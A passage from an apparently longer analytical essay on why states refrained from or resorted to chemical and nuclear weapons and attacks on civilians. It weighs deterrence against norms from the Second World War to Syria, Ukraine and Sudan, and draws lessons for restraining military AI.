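*Chemical weapons and deterrence* (Moon, 1984) examines the Second World War as a case of deterrence, and a good deal of evidence supports that reading. In May 1942 the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, publicly threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas on the Soviet Union, which lacked the bombers to carry out such a threat itself. In *Holding Their Breath* (EuropeNow, 2024), a review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey, the historian Richard Overy adds that the Royal Air Force expanded its stock of gas bombs in 1943–44 and listed German cities to attack with them.

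German leaders had reasons to take the threat of retaliation seriously. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, said at the Nuremberg trials that the army relied heavily on horses, so retaliation with gas would have crippled its supply lines. Otto Ambros, a scientist close to the Nazi leadership, exaggerated to Hitler the damage the Allies could do in return. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, because Göring was explaining himself after a defeat and nobody can be sure how much Ambros swayed Hitler. If Ambros did sway him, Germany held back partly because it overestimated the Allies' ability to retaliate.

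Preparing to retaliate was itself dangerous. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship at Bari in Italy that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas killed 83 military personnel. The Allies hid what had happened, fearing that Germany would take the bombs as a sign of a coming attack and strike first. They also struggled to decide what would justify retaliation. According to Overy's summary of Dorsey's account, they needed solid knowledge that the enemy had approved gas as a tactic. They lacked hard evidence of that even for China, where Japan was using it.

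Deterrence does not easily explain why Germany kept gas off the battlefield in the last months of the war. By the spring of 1945, Hitler faced certain defeat and had little left to lose from retaliation. One reason may be that Germany's transport and air force had collapsed, and another may be that officers who expected to outlive the regime were reluctant to use gas.

Price and Tannenwald object more generally that fear of retaliation did not stop either side from burning the other's cities or sinking its merchant ships. They argue that gas was different because decades of condemnation had made its use a symbolic threshold. Overy finds the same contrast puzzling and thinks the origins of the special dread of gas are not entirely clear. Schelling's argument about clear limits offers a partial explanation that does not depend on moral feeling. Using no gas at all was a clear limit, whereas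 bombing could spread gradually from a factory to the streets around it. Gas may also have seemed less useful because masks and protective clothing work against it, though military staffs often rated it highly.

The studies that Price and Tannenwald review mostly agree on three causes of restraint: threats of retaliation, abhorrence reinforced by the Geneva Protocol, and forces that were not ready for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald argue that the norm against gas also explains the third, because it had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. On this view, a norm can restrain even a leader who does not share it. Churchill called it "absurd to consider morality" when deciding whether to use gas, and in 1940 he was willing to use it against an invading army on British beaches. But Germany never invaded, so that restraint was not tested. The argument also depends on a guess, which no record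 can confirm, about what armies would have done without the norm.

None of these causes protected the civilians Germany already held. While Germany refrained from using gas on the battlefield, it used Zyklon B, a pesticide, to murder Jews and members of other minorities in the camps. Its restraint on the battlefield therefore cannot have come from an aversion to gassing people.

### General Marshall's proposal

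In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese. American planners hoped that gas would reduce losses in storming Japan's island strongholds and, later, the home islands. Price and Tannenwald treat American restraint in the Pacific as evidence for the norm, because gas would have been highly effective against troops in caves and tunnels and the United States had no retaliation to fear. The claim about retaliation is too strong, since Japan had gas and had used it in China. Marshall's proposal also raises doubts about how firm the norm was.

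In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) explains Marshall's proposal with psychological research on protected values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary gains such as money but may weigh against each other. For Marshall, the international norm against gas conflicted with a commander's duty to his own soldiers, many of whom would die in an invasion. Dolan argues that such a conflict can stop a taboo from restraining an individual. Whether the state then breaks the taboo may depend on how many other decision-makers, and how much of society, see the same conflict.

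The United States did not adopt the proposal, and Japan surrendered before an invasion could put the restraint to its hardest test. Marshall commanded the army of the winning side and was neither fanatical nor desperate, yet he was willing to consider gas for a reason that many of his fellow citizens would have found honourable.

### A statistical comparison

Single cases can fit either explanation, so in 2019 political scientists compared the two statistically, using twentieth-century wars between states. For each year of a war, they recorded whether each state used gas against each opponent. Iraq's conduct towards Iran in 1985 is one observation, and Iran's towards Iraq that year is another. The analysis concentrated on states with a chemical weapons capability, because only they could show restraint.

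The researchers built two measures of the norm's strength, drawing on the Geneva Protocol. Their data also covered factors such as military and industrial power, chemical weapons programmes, alliances and the ability to build nuclear weapons. They then used factor analysis to combine related indicators into a few underlying scores. Norms explained non-use better than deterrence did.

The result gives Price and Tannenwald only modest support. The researchers call their norm measures experimental. A score based on treaty membership tends to rise over time, so it may reflect other changes since 1925, such as better conventional weapons. Deterrence is just as hard to measure, because it depends on what leaders believed about their enemies, and the Ambros story suggests those beliefs can be far from the truth. Successive years of one war are also not independent tests, since a government that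 used gas one year is more likely to use it the next.

The study excludes civil wars, which is its most serious limit on the question of civilians. It therefore leaves out Syria, and a study of wars between states cannot capture a government gassing its own citizens, as Iraq did at Halabja. Civilians were most plainly the target in these cases, so the finding that norms restrain states from gassing one another's armies may not extend to such attacks.

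### Syria and the strength of the taboo

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and killed some 1,400 people, according to the count Price used two months later in a post on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva. Price argued that the attack was unexpectedly strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons. Both sides denied using gas, many governments condemned its use, and Syria agreed under pressure to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans both possession and use. Governments had reacted far less when Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s. In Price's view, a norm can survive a violation, and its strength depends on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond.

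The American Legion (2013) published the argument that events would have gone very differently if President Obama had played down the attack, as the Reagan administration did with Iraq's. If that is right, a forecast that relies on the taboo is partly a forecast of how a few powerful governments will respond to a breach.

The attacks continued. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people, and a chlorine attack on Douma a year later that killed 43. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase after the Khan Shaykhun attack, but this did not prevent the attack on Douma. Syria had also kept part of its arsenal. In August 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria had never declared, according to Asharq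 Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Price was right that no government would start defending gas as a legitimate weapon and that there would be no rush of imitators. But his evidence concerns what governments say. A leader who fears only punishment would also deny an attack, so denials cannot show that anyone feels bound by the norm. The claim of a stronger taboo also predicted Syria's own conduct poorly. The outcry may have done more to move Syria from sarin to chlorine, which has many civilian uses and is easier to explain away, than to change its intentions.

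Price also acknowledged that about 100,000 deaths from other weapons in Syria had not moved outside governments to act. In a discussion of his post, the political scientist Charli Carpenter worried that the focus on gas might make conventional atrocities easier to commit. Price had already argued in the post that nobody had shown that governments would have done more without that focus. His point is fair, but the taboo on chemical weapons did not protect most of Syria's civilians.

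### Ukraine and Sudan

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, marked the destruction of the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Two years later, its director-general expressed great concern in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) about the growing number of alleged attacks.

Most of the confirmed evidence from Ukraine concerns CS, a tear gas. The Convention lets police use it on rioters but forbids it as a method of warfare (The Moscow Times, 2025). Soldiers who meet an unknown gas cannot tell at once whether it is lethal, and they may respond as if it were. In its first report on samples from the front, the OPCW (2024) found CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench. Two more reports in 2025 also confirmed CS, the second from samples that included the remains of a drone. The reports did not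 name the attacker.

Ukraine's own investigation, carried out with OPCW help, did assign blame, finding that Russia had used tear gas on Ukrainian troops, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy dismissed the 79-page report as based on a fabricated social media post. Ukraine (2026) counts more than 12,500 incidents in total. The United States also accuses Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia makes the same charge against Ukraine over two incidents in 2026, as Aleshin (2026) reported for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

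If Ukraine's count is roughly right, this is the gradual erosion we would expect from Schelling's argument, with thousands of minor breaches adding up to a regular tactic. Ukraine could have answered with tear gas, but that possibility evidently did not deter Russia. Restraint has held better for the more lethal agents, though the dispute over chloropicrin makes it hard to say how well.

The evidence from Sudan is thinner, though the alleged weapon is deadlier. In September 2024, aircraft reportedly dropped barrels of chlorine on a military base and on the Al-Jaili oil refinery, both north of Khartoum. The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, who are fighting the army, held the refinery area. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) cites two witnesses who said that about 20 refinery workers developed acute breathing problems. In 2025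 the US government announced that it had determined Sudan used chemical weapons, and it imposed sanctions. Former OPCW officials who interviewed eight witnesses found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals, but could not identify the substance or conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon. Documents that Middle Eastern security officials gave The Washington Post pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, but governments in the region have their own interests in the war.

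Two years after the alleged attacks, the OPCW has published no finding on who was responsible. In November 2026 Sudan failed to keep its seat on the organisation's Executive Council for the term starting in May 2027. Losing the seat would be a mild penalty for using chemical weapons. allAfrica links the loss to the allegations, but Rwanda, which faces none, lost its seat in the same change.

### What carries over to AI

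The chemical record suggests that a forecast about military AI should specify the victim as well as the attacker. Iraq gassed Kurds and Iranians but not the American-led coalition, and Japan made a similar distinction. A government might likewise choose not to use drones against the cities of a rival that also has them, yet use targeting software against a minority at home or villages in rebel territory. Its restraint towards the rival would be weak evidence that those people were safe.

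Marshall's reasoning also applies to military AI, which armies already justify as a way to keep their own soldiers alive. A leader who loosens a limit on it can appeal to a duty that the public shares, whereas leaders could only occasionally justify gas this way.

Armies' lack of readiness to use gas helped to keep it out of the Second World War, but a similar lack of readiness is unlikely to restrain armies that already use AI for lawful operations. Gas was also fairly easy for most armies to give up because they had other ways to do the same job. Few people would say that AI as a whole is as easy to give up, though they might say so of narrower uses, such as weapons that find and attack people without human supervision.

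Inspectors would have less evidence to work with for military AI than for chemical weapons. CS, a tear gas, stays in soil and on grenade fragments, and two laboratories can test the same sample separately. A drone strike leaves wreckage, but the wreckage may not show whether software or a person chose the target, or what instructions the software had. Even with a physical substance to look for, investigators in Sudan still lack the access and samples to settle the chemical weapons allegations.

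AI is more like chlorine than sarin because it has many peaceful uses. Sarin has almost none, so possessing it is itself suspicious. Chlorine is used to purify water, and according to the Washington Post's documents, the shipments to Sudan were originally for civilian use. The Convention bans such chemicals for hostile purposes and permits them for others. A treaty on AI would need a similar rule, and its inspectors would have to prove what a system was intended for, which is harder than finding a stockpile.

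The 1899 ban did not prevent the use of gas in 1915, but it gave the negotiators of 1925 a precedent. This is some encouragement for supporters of an early AI treaty. An early agreement on autonomous weapons could likewise fail to protect civilians in its first war and still make a later agreement possible.

Even a lasting taboo on one kind of weapon would not cover others. Syria's government killed far more people with bombs and shells than with gas, but foreign governments reacted less strongly to the bombing and shelling. A state could honour a ban on autonomous weapons and still kill civilians with artillery, or with targeting software that requires an officer to approve each name.

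## The record of nuclear weapons

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 130,000 people immediately, according to figures Avey cites in *Tempting Fate*. Nuclear weapons have never been used in war since, although armies have used poison gas repeatedly. Few people expected this. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years, as Tannenwald recalls in *The Nuclear Taboo*. By the 1980s the world had nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons.

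Leaders may have feared retaliation, come to see nuclear weapons as forbidden, or been lucky. All three explanations can be partly right, but a forecast about AI depends on which mattered most, because AI weapons meet some of the conditions for restraint and not others.

### Fear of retaliation

Deterrence depends on how much damage retaliation would do and how likely it is. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, call these cost and credibility, and complain that recent research treats them as one. During the Cold War they led to different policies. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz emphasised cost, and thought the mere possibility of a nuclear reply was enough to deter anyone. Schelling emphasised credibility, and looked for ways leaders could show they meant their threats. When President Eisenhower threatened massive retaliation in the 1950s, critics objected that an enemy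 might not believe a threat that would leave an American president to choose between surrender and suicide.

In the repeated game described earlier, the damage from retaliation is R−P, the credibility of the threat is part of q, and the threshold for restraint depends on the product of R−P and q. Retaliation that would do a hundred times as much damage therefore deters equally well at a hundredth of the probability. This is why nuclear deterrence can survive serious doubt about whether anyone would carry out the threat. Sanctions or air strikes in response to drone attacks on civilians would do far less damage, so the threat of them has to be much more believable.

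The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 provides some of the best evidence for deterrence. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the reasoning of key members of the committee that advised President Kennedy and finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of American choices. But the two superpowers also never fought a conventional war with each other, and Tannenwald notes that some scholars think rich countries no longer wanted to fight major wars anyway. If so, fear of nuclear weapons explains less of the superpowers' restraint than it seems to.

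Deterrence also does not easily explain why states refrained from using nuclear weapons against enemies who had none. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. The United States did not use them in three such wars, and historians can trace much of what its leaders said in private.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) compares American decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons. During the Korean War, some of President Truman's advisers considered bombing a large dam on the Yalu River. The air force chief tried the largest conventional bomb in the arsenal, which barely scarred the dam, and reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy it. Truman refused to use one, and later wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

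Eisenhower was readier to use the bomb. In March 1953 he told his advisers that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. That May his National Security Council approved a plan to attack China if peace talks failed, using mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and then atomic weapons to kill them in the open. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concedes that non-use in Korea was partly due to this good fortune, but argues that the emerging taboo had delayed any use of the bomb by preventing a casual decision. The plan shows how weak the taboo still was. Even so, the leaders' private discussions, in which they had no enemy to impress, show that they felt constrained by it.

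Vietnam is a harder test, because the United States lost. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons, though officials did worry about a wider war with China. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, tried to interest State Department planners in nuclear devices that would have only conventional effects on the target. In one design, the explosion would take place in the United States, but the planners still refused. Cohen concluded that they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever the type of explosive and wherever it was detonated.

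In 1969 President Nixon's staff planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on mountain passes along its supply route. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests against the war. Tannenwald thinks that he did not share the nuclear taboo but was restrained by other people's belief in it. She adds that he would probably have used tactical nuclear weapons if he could have kept them secret, as he did the bombing of Cambodia. Public disapproval could stop him only because nobody can hide a nuclear explosion, whereas an army can hide the settings of its targeting software.

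By the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders ruled out using nuclear weapons almost automatically. American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand of them, and a small one could have hit Iraqi troops in the desert with few civilians nearby. But President Bush had decided in December 1990 not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas. His chief of staff reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that".

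In the same war, coalition bombing wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and vast numbers of people then died from disease and a lack of food, water and medical care. Tannenwald argues that the stigma on nuclear weapons draws attention away from such harm and can make other weapons seem legitimate.

### Were the stakes high enough?

A sceptic can reply that none of these wars threatened the survival of the United States. Avey explains why wars that threaten a nuclear state's survival are rare. From 1945 to 2010 there were sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, compared with nineteen between non-nuclear states. The non-nuclear governments dared to fight nuclear states because they kept their aims limited enough that they thought a nuclear strike would not be worthwhile for the other side. In Avey's theory, a non-nuclear state with a strong army has to be especially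 careful, because it poses a greater threat.

Egypt in 1973 and Iraq in 1990 took precautions against nuclear attack, according to *Article Review 57* (Lanoszka, 2016), which discusses an earlier study by Avey. They therefore did not rely on the taboo alone. Although American leaders repeatedly called victory in Vietnam vital, as Tannenwald can point out, they lost prestige and an ally there but no American city. The record therefore provides little evidence of what a nuclear state would do if an enemy were about to overrun it.

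*Nuclear taboo*, a 2005 post, argues instead that nuclear weapons had very little to offer in any practical situation. The best evidence is a study of Vietnam in 1966–67 by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government. According to the Los Angeles Times article *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, they estimated that cutting supply routes such as the Ho Chi Minh Trail would take 3,000 tactical nuclear weapons a year. They also judged that the enemy could clear or reroute the roads fairly easily. American forces, crowded into 14 large bases, would have been far better targets if China or the Soviet Union had given the other side nuclear weapons. Extracts in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* show that the study found "no decisive military advantage" in using the weapons, even if only the United States did so.

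If nuclear weapons would have been useless in a war, not using them is weak evidence that norms matter. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* interprets the US decision not to use them in Vietnam this way, and points out that the same kind of calculation about usefulness had favoured using the bomb on Japan.

But usefulness and morality are hard to separate. Tannenwald notes that officers who favoured nuclear use in Korea tended to see good targets, while those who opposed it saw none. Truman's dislike of the bomb had also slowed planning, so hardly any troops had trained to use it on a battlefield. JASON itself listed the anger of allies among the drawbacks. The taboo probably made nuclear use harder to propose and easier to reject, and Cohen's experience is difficult to explain without it. It is much less certain that the taboo would survive a desperate war. *How Durable Is the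 Nuclear Weapons Taboo* compares it with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing, which failed, and concludes that the taboo is more fragile than most analysts think. Surveys such as *Atomic Aversion* have also found only weak public opposition to nuclear use.

### Two near-misses

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later said that both sides had "absolutely lucked out" (quoted in Hatfield, *Luck in war*). Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were both looking for a way to avoid war. But on 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges around a Soviet submarine to make it surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost touch with Moscow. By one officer's account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, before Vasily Arkhipov,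 a senior officer on board, helped to calm him. Other veterans dispute how close the captain came to firing.

Deterrence restrained the two leaders, who knew how destructive a nuclear war would be. It had less effect on a captain who thought the war might already have started, and it could not make the destroyers' crews cautious about a torpedo they didn't know existed. A government's restraint protects people only if its forces know what is happening and obey orders.

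The second case is a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the warning was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov did not command any missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so nobody can say how close the incident came to starting a war.

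In 1983, Stanislav Petrov doubted a Soviet satellite warning of an American missile attack and reported it as a false alarm. The taboo on first use had little to do with the outcome, since Soviet leaders who believed the warning would have thought they were retaliating. Deterrence had made the satellites' error more dangerous, because the threat of a quick reply pressed everyone to decide before the missiles landed. An automated response that relied on the satellites would have removed Petrov's chance to question the warning.

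Both incidents show that a restrained adversary can still attack by mistake, although both ended with someone waiting and neither shows that leaders secretly wanted nuclear war. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous, and eighty-one years without a nuclear attack cannot show how small the risk was.

### When the weapon becomes more precise

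Newer nuclear weapons would kill far fewer people in some attacks. The American Minuteman III missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead, about twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and half of these warheads would land within 120 to 200 metres of their targets. The B61-12 bomb has a minimum yield of 0.3 kilotons, and half of these bombs may land within five metres of their targets. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman warheads, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons that explode in the air. They stress that any nuclear weapon would still devastate a crowded city, and that fire and radiation are unpredictable.

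Small nuclear weapons weaken restraint based on fear of retaliation, because a leader might expect a small strike to bring a small reply, or none. They also weaken restraint based on concern for civilians, because a strike on a remote base might kill few of them. A taboo on all nuclear weapons is unaffected, since it covers small ones too.

Supporters reply that precise weapons strengthen deterrence because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat to use them. In the game's terms, precision raises q, the chance of retaliation, but lowers R−P, the damage retaliation would do. Retaliation that does a tenth of the damage deters as well as before only if it is ten times as likely, which is impossible if the chance was already above one in ten.

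Goddard and Larkin also describe how precision changes the moral argument. Campaigners condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, which lets supporters of precise ones answer that theirs are not. When American Catholic bishops attacked deterrence in the 1980s for relying on mass slaughter, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter responded by calling for precise nuclear weapons. If such arguments succeed, people could come to judge weapons by whether they are precise rather than whether they are nuclear. IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* explains that norms often conflict, so there is always room to choose one over another.

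Something similar has already happened with drones. Goddard and Larkin cite research showing how drones and precision weapons unsettled the norm against assassination. Once strikes became accurate and cheap, people defending them could describe them as self-defence that spared bystanders. Companies and governments that promote AI weapons as able to distinguish civilians from fighters can make the same case. Better software would weaken the objection that machines cannot make this distinction, but not the objection to any machine choosing whom to kill.

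A rule based on the category would probably last longer, but it would forbid even a system that spared civilians, much as the State Department's planners rejected devices that Cohen thought more discriminating than ordinary explosives. Greater accuracy also does not guarantee fewer deaths. If a weapon halves the number of bystanders killed in each strike, but commanders order three times as many strikes, total bystander deaths rise by half.

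### Nuclear restraint in 2025–26

Nuclear threats have become more common since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. President Putin has warned that Russia would use nuclear weapons to protect its existence and sovereignty, and in 2024 his government widened the circumstances in which its doctrine allows their use. In August 2025 President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to remarks by a former Russian president. Scholars quoted in World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* caution that threats are a poor measure of the taboo, which forbids only the use of nuclear weapons.

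States' actions have been more reassuring. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. These losses came closer to a nuclear state's vital interests than anything the United States suffered in Vietnam, though they did not threaten Russia's survival. Defense Priorities, a think tank, sees Putin's choice not to attack countries under American protection as an effect of deterrence. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025 and then stopped.

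The treaty that banned American and Russian land-based medium-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, which capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Nearly every nuclear-armed state is modernising its arsenal, and Goddard and Larkin report that the United States plans low-yield weapons for sea-launched cruise missiles. About seventy states have ratified a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

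### How AI differs

Nine states have nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to obtain. Many more governments, as well as armed groups, can buy drones and targeting software. The restraint of a few nuclear states that have watched each other for decades may not extend to dozens of new users of military AI.

Monitoring stations can also detect an underground nuclear test from far away, so rivals know roughly what the others can do. But an army can test targeting software on recorded drone footage in an ordinary office, and change it overnight with an update. Outsiders may not know the army is using the software, even in war. A nuclear attack would also be easier to trace than an attack that used such software.

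The clearest difference between military AI and nuclear weapons is that AI has no unmistakable threshold like the one between nuclear and conventional weapons. But people had to build that threshold. Tannenwald (2005) recounts in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* how American leaders in the 1950s expected small nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Protesters, states without the bomb and the United Nations opposed this, often against Washington's wishes. That history offers some encouragement to supporters of limits on AI, but their task is harder. Compliance with a limit on AI might depend on whether a person really considered an attack before approving it, which is harder to establish than whether a nuclear weapon has exploded.

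Nuclear deterrence would be an odd model for protecting civilians from military AI, even if it could be copied perfectly. Avey explains that nuclear punishment works by harming or threatening the enemy's population. Each side's cities are safe only as long as the other side decides not to destroy them. A government that copied this arrangement for AI would have to build the same means of killing civilians that it wanted to deter its adversary from using.

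## Statistical studies of attacks on civilians

Unlike a ban on gas or nuclear weapons, the rule against attacking civilians covers every means of killing, from rifles to starvation. Armies have broken it far more often than they have broken such bans. In the Second World War, both sides at first held back from bombing cities, but the bombing that followed was one of the rule's largest failures. Political scientists have also compared the conduct of states across nearly two centuries of wars to find the conditions in which governments attack civilians.

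### How the limits on city bombing failed

Between the world wars, governments tried to agree on rules for bombing but never concluded a treaty. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) recounts that when Britain and Germany went to war in 1939, they agreed not to bomb each other's undefended cities and civilians. They kept to this for about nine months. The limit did not protect Poles, and Germany bombed Warsaw in the first weeks of the war. Historians still argue over whether Warsaw counted as a defended city.

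On the night of 11 May 1940, the day after Germany attacked in the west, British bombers raided Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. Four days later the cabinet approved a bombing offensive against Germany. The Germans did not respond in kind, and Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had panicked.

Britain treated a German mistake very differently. On 24 August, twelve German bombers looking for aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London hit the city instead, killing four people. Churchill had good reason to suspect an accident, but he called for retaliation the next day and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. He had asked in July about being ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September, so he may have been waiting for an excuse. Germany began its mass raids on London on 7 September.

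Legro explains the contrast by what each air force saw as its purpose. The German air force trained mainly to support the army and saw little value in a campaign against cities. The British air force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland. The positions were reversed at sea. German submarine crews trained to hunt merchant ships, and on the day Britain declared war one of them sank the passenger liner *Athenia* against Hitler's explicit orders, killing 112 people. The British navy saw little value in submarine attacks on trade. That December a British submarine surfaced to stop and search the German liner *Bremen*, as the law required, but the liner escaped when a German aircraft appeared. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the submarine could lawfully have torpedoed it. These are only a few incidents, but the character of either government can't easily explain the reversal.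 It suggests that anyone forecasting an adversary's restraint should look at what its armed forces have trained to do.

*The Road to Total War* (Sallagar 1969), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, finds less restraint in Hitler's conduct than Legro does. On this account, Hitler had no scruples about bombing cities. He held back for nine months because he was saving terror raids for an enemy already close to defeat, and he hoped that Britain would accept a settlement after France fell. When Britain refused and he had to keep postponing his invasion, destroying London offered a way to avoid humiliation. Sallagar thinks he would have attacked the city even if Britain had never bombed Berlin.

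Fear of retaliation did not stop Britain from bombing German cities, though its planners had dreaded a "knockout blow" from the air for years. Sallagar suggests that the long wait for the blow had dulled the fear. Britain also moved towards city bombing in steps that each seemed too small to provoke a catastrophe. In May 1940 the cabinet allowed attacks on targets "as closely related as possible" to military ones. Crews flying at night could rarely hit a particular factory, so they bombed towns thought to contain one. When the cabinet made the morale of German civilians the main aim in 1942, it was approving what the crews already did. This gradual escalation fits Schelling's argument about limits of degree.

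British leaders also wrongly expected Germany to answer each raid with a similar one. The Nazis instead used small raids as a pretext for enormous ones. An attacker who expects proportionate retaliation may therefore underestimate the response to a small breach.

Japan tried to deter bombing by threatening to punish airmen, according to a draft of Morrow's book on the laws of war in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a set of papers from a law seminar at New York University. A Japanese law of 1942 made air raids on Japan punishable by death or long imprisonment. An officer later testified that the law was partly meant to frighten American mothers into opposing the war. American aircraft still burned 22 per cent of the buildings in the city of Fukuoka in June 1945. On 15 August, officers there beheaded seventeen captured airmen after the emperor had announced the surrender,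 when the killings could no longer deter anyone.

### Which rules armies keep

In *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow set out to explain why the laws of war have limited violence in some situations and not in others. His data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. He and his assistants split each war into pairs of enemies and judged how each state treated the other on nine issues, including prisoners, civilians, bombing and chemical weapons. They rated how serious and how frequent the violations were, then combined the ratings into a four-level scale, from full compliance (1) to noncompliance (4).

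States complied fully in 41 per cent of the 947 cases with evidence, showed high compliance in 32 per cent and low compliance in 21 per cent. In the other 6 per cent, they committed major violations so often that the rule hardly mattered. Compliance varied widely by issue. Adding the compliance levels for the two enemies gives a score from 2, when both comply fully, to 8, when neither complies at all.

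| Issue | Pairs of enemies | Pairs in which at least one side broke the rules | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 2.5 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 3.3 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 | 3.4 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 3.6 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 4.2 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 57 | 4.2 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 4.6 |
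| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 88 | 5.1 |

*Declarations of war, the ninth issue, are left out because a state can break that rule only once, at the outset.*

The coding rules exaggerate the gap between the top and bottom rows. If nobody reported that a state had used gas, the researchers recorded full compliance. They did this even for the many states that had no gas, on the assumption that those states could have made some. For attacks on civilians, where the researchers had evidence about only one side, they assumed that the other had also committed some violations, since even well-disciplined armies do. The finding that 88 of 90 pairs broke the rules on civilians is therefore partly an assumption. Both defaults are reasonable guesses, and a large difference would probably remain without them.

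Morrow attributes the ranking to who can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders supply it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a prisoner. When soldiers break a rule against orders, the enemy can also mistake the violation for policy, because the two are hard to tell apart. Civilians are also less able than soldiers to retaliate.

A ban on a weapon is also easier for an army to obey, because the army can do the same job in other ways. Legro notes that the Allies used flamethrowers to burn Japanese soldiers alive in caves, while some people considered it illegitimate to use gas for the same task. But a government that wants to terrorise a population has no permitted alternative, because the rule protecting civilians forbids the aim itself. An army's restraint in using a weapon is therefore poor evidence that it will refrain from attacking civilians.

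### Whether treaties protect civilians

After controlling for the issue, the balance of power, the intensity of the war and the enemy's conduct, Morrow finds that states are somewhat more likely to comply fully when both enemies have ratified the relevant treaty. Each side's conduct also follows the other's more closely, by between 28 and 162 per cent depending on the comparison. The effect of ratification is less clear in the raw figures, where states complied fully in 42 per cent of cases when both sides had ratified and 39 per cent otherwise.

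On this reading, a treaty works because each side learns from it what to expect of the other. When one side broke a rule, the chance that the other would commit its own first violation within five days was almost five in six. That fits the theory of reciprocity, though Morrow cautions that his dates cannot show that the second violation was a response to the first. Two armies in the same brutal campaign may begin to commit crimes at about the same time for the same reasons.

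*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) reports that democracies comply more with treaties they have ratified than with those they have not, but that ratification makes no such difference to other governments. A dictatorship's signature on a new treaty is therefore weak evidence by itself that it will comply.

*Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book by the law professor Chilton, illustrates the theory with Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 4 per cent of captured soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners, more than three million people. Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the relevant treaties, and the Soviet Union had not. But the Nazis also regarded the Soviet peoples as racially inferior, so the missing ratification cannot fully explain the difference. Japan's and Italy's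 use of gas raised the same problem.

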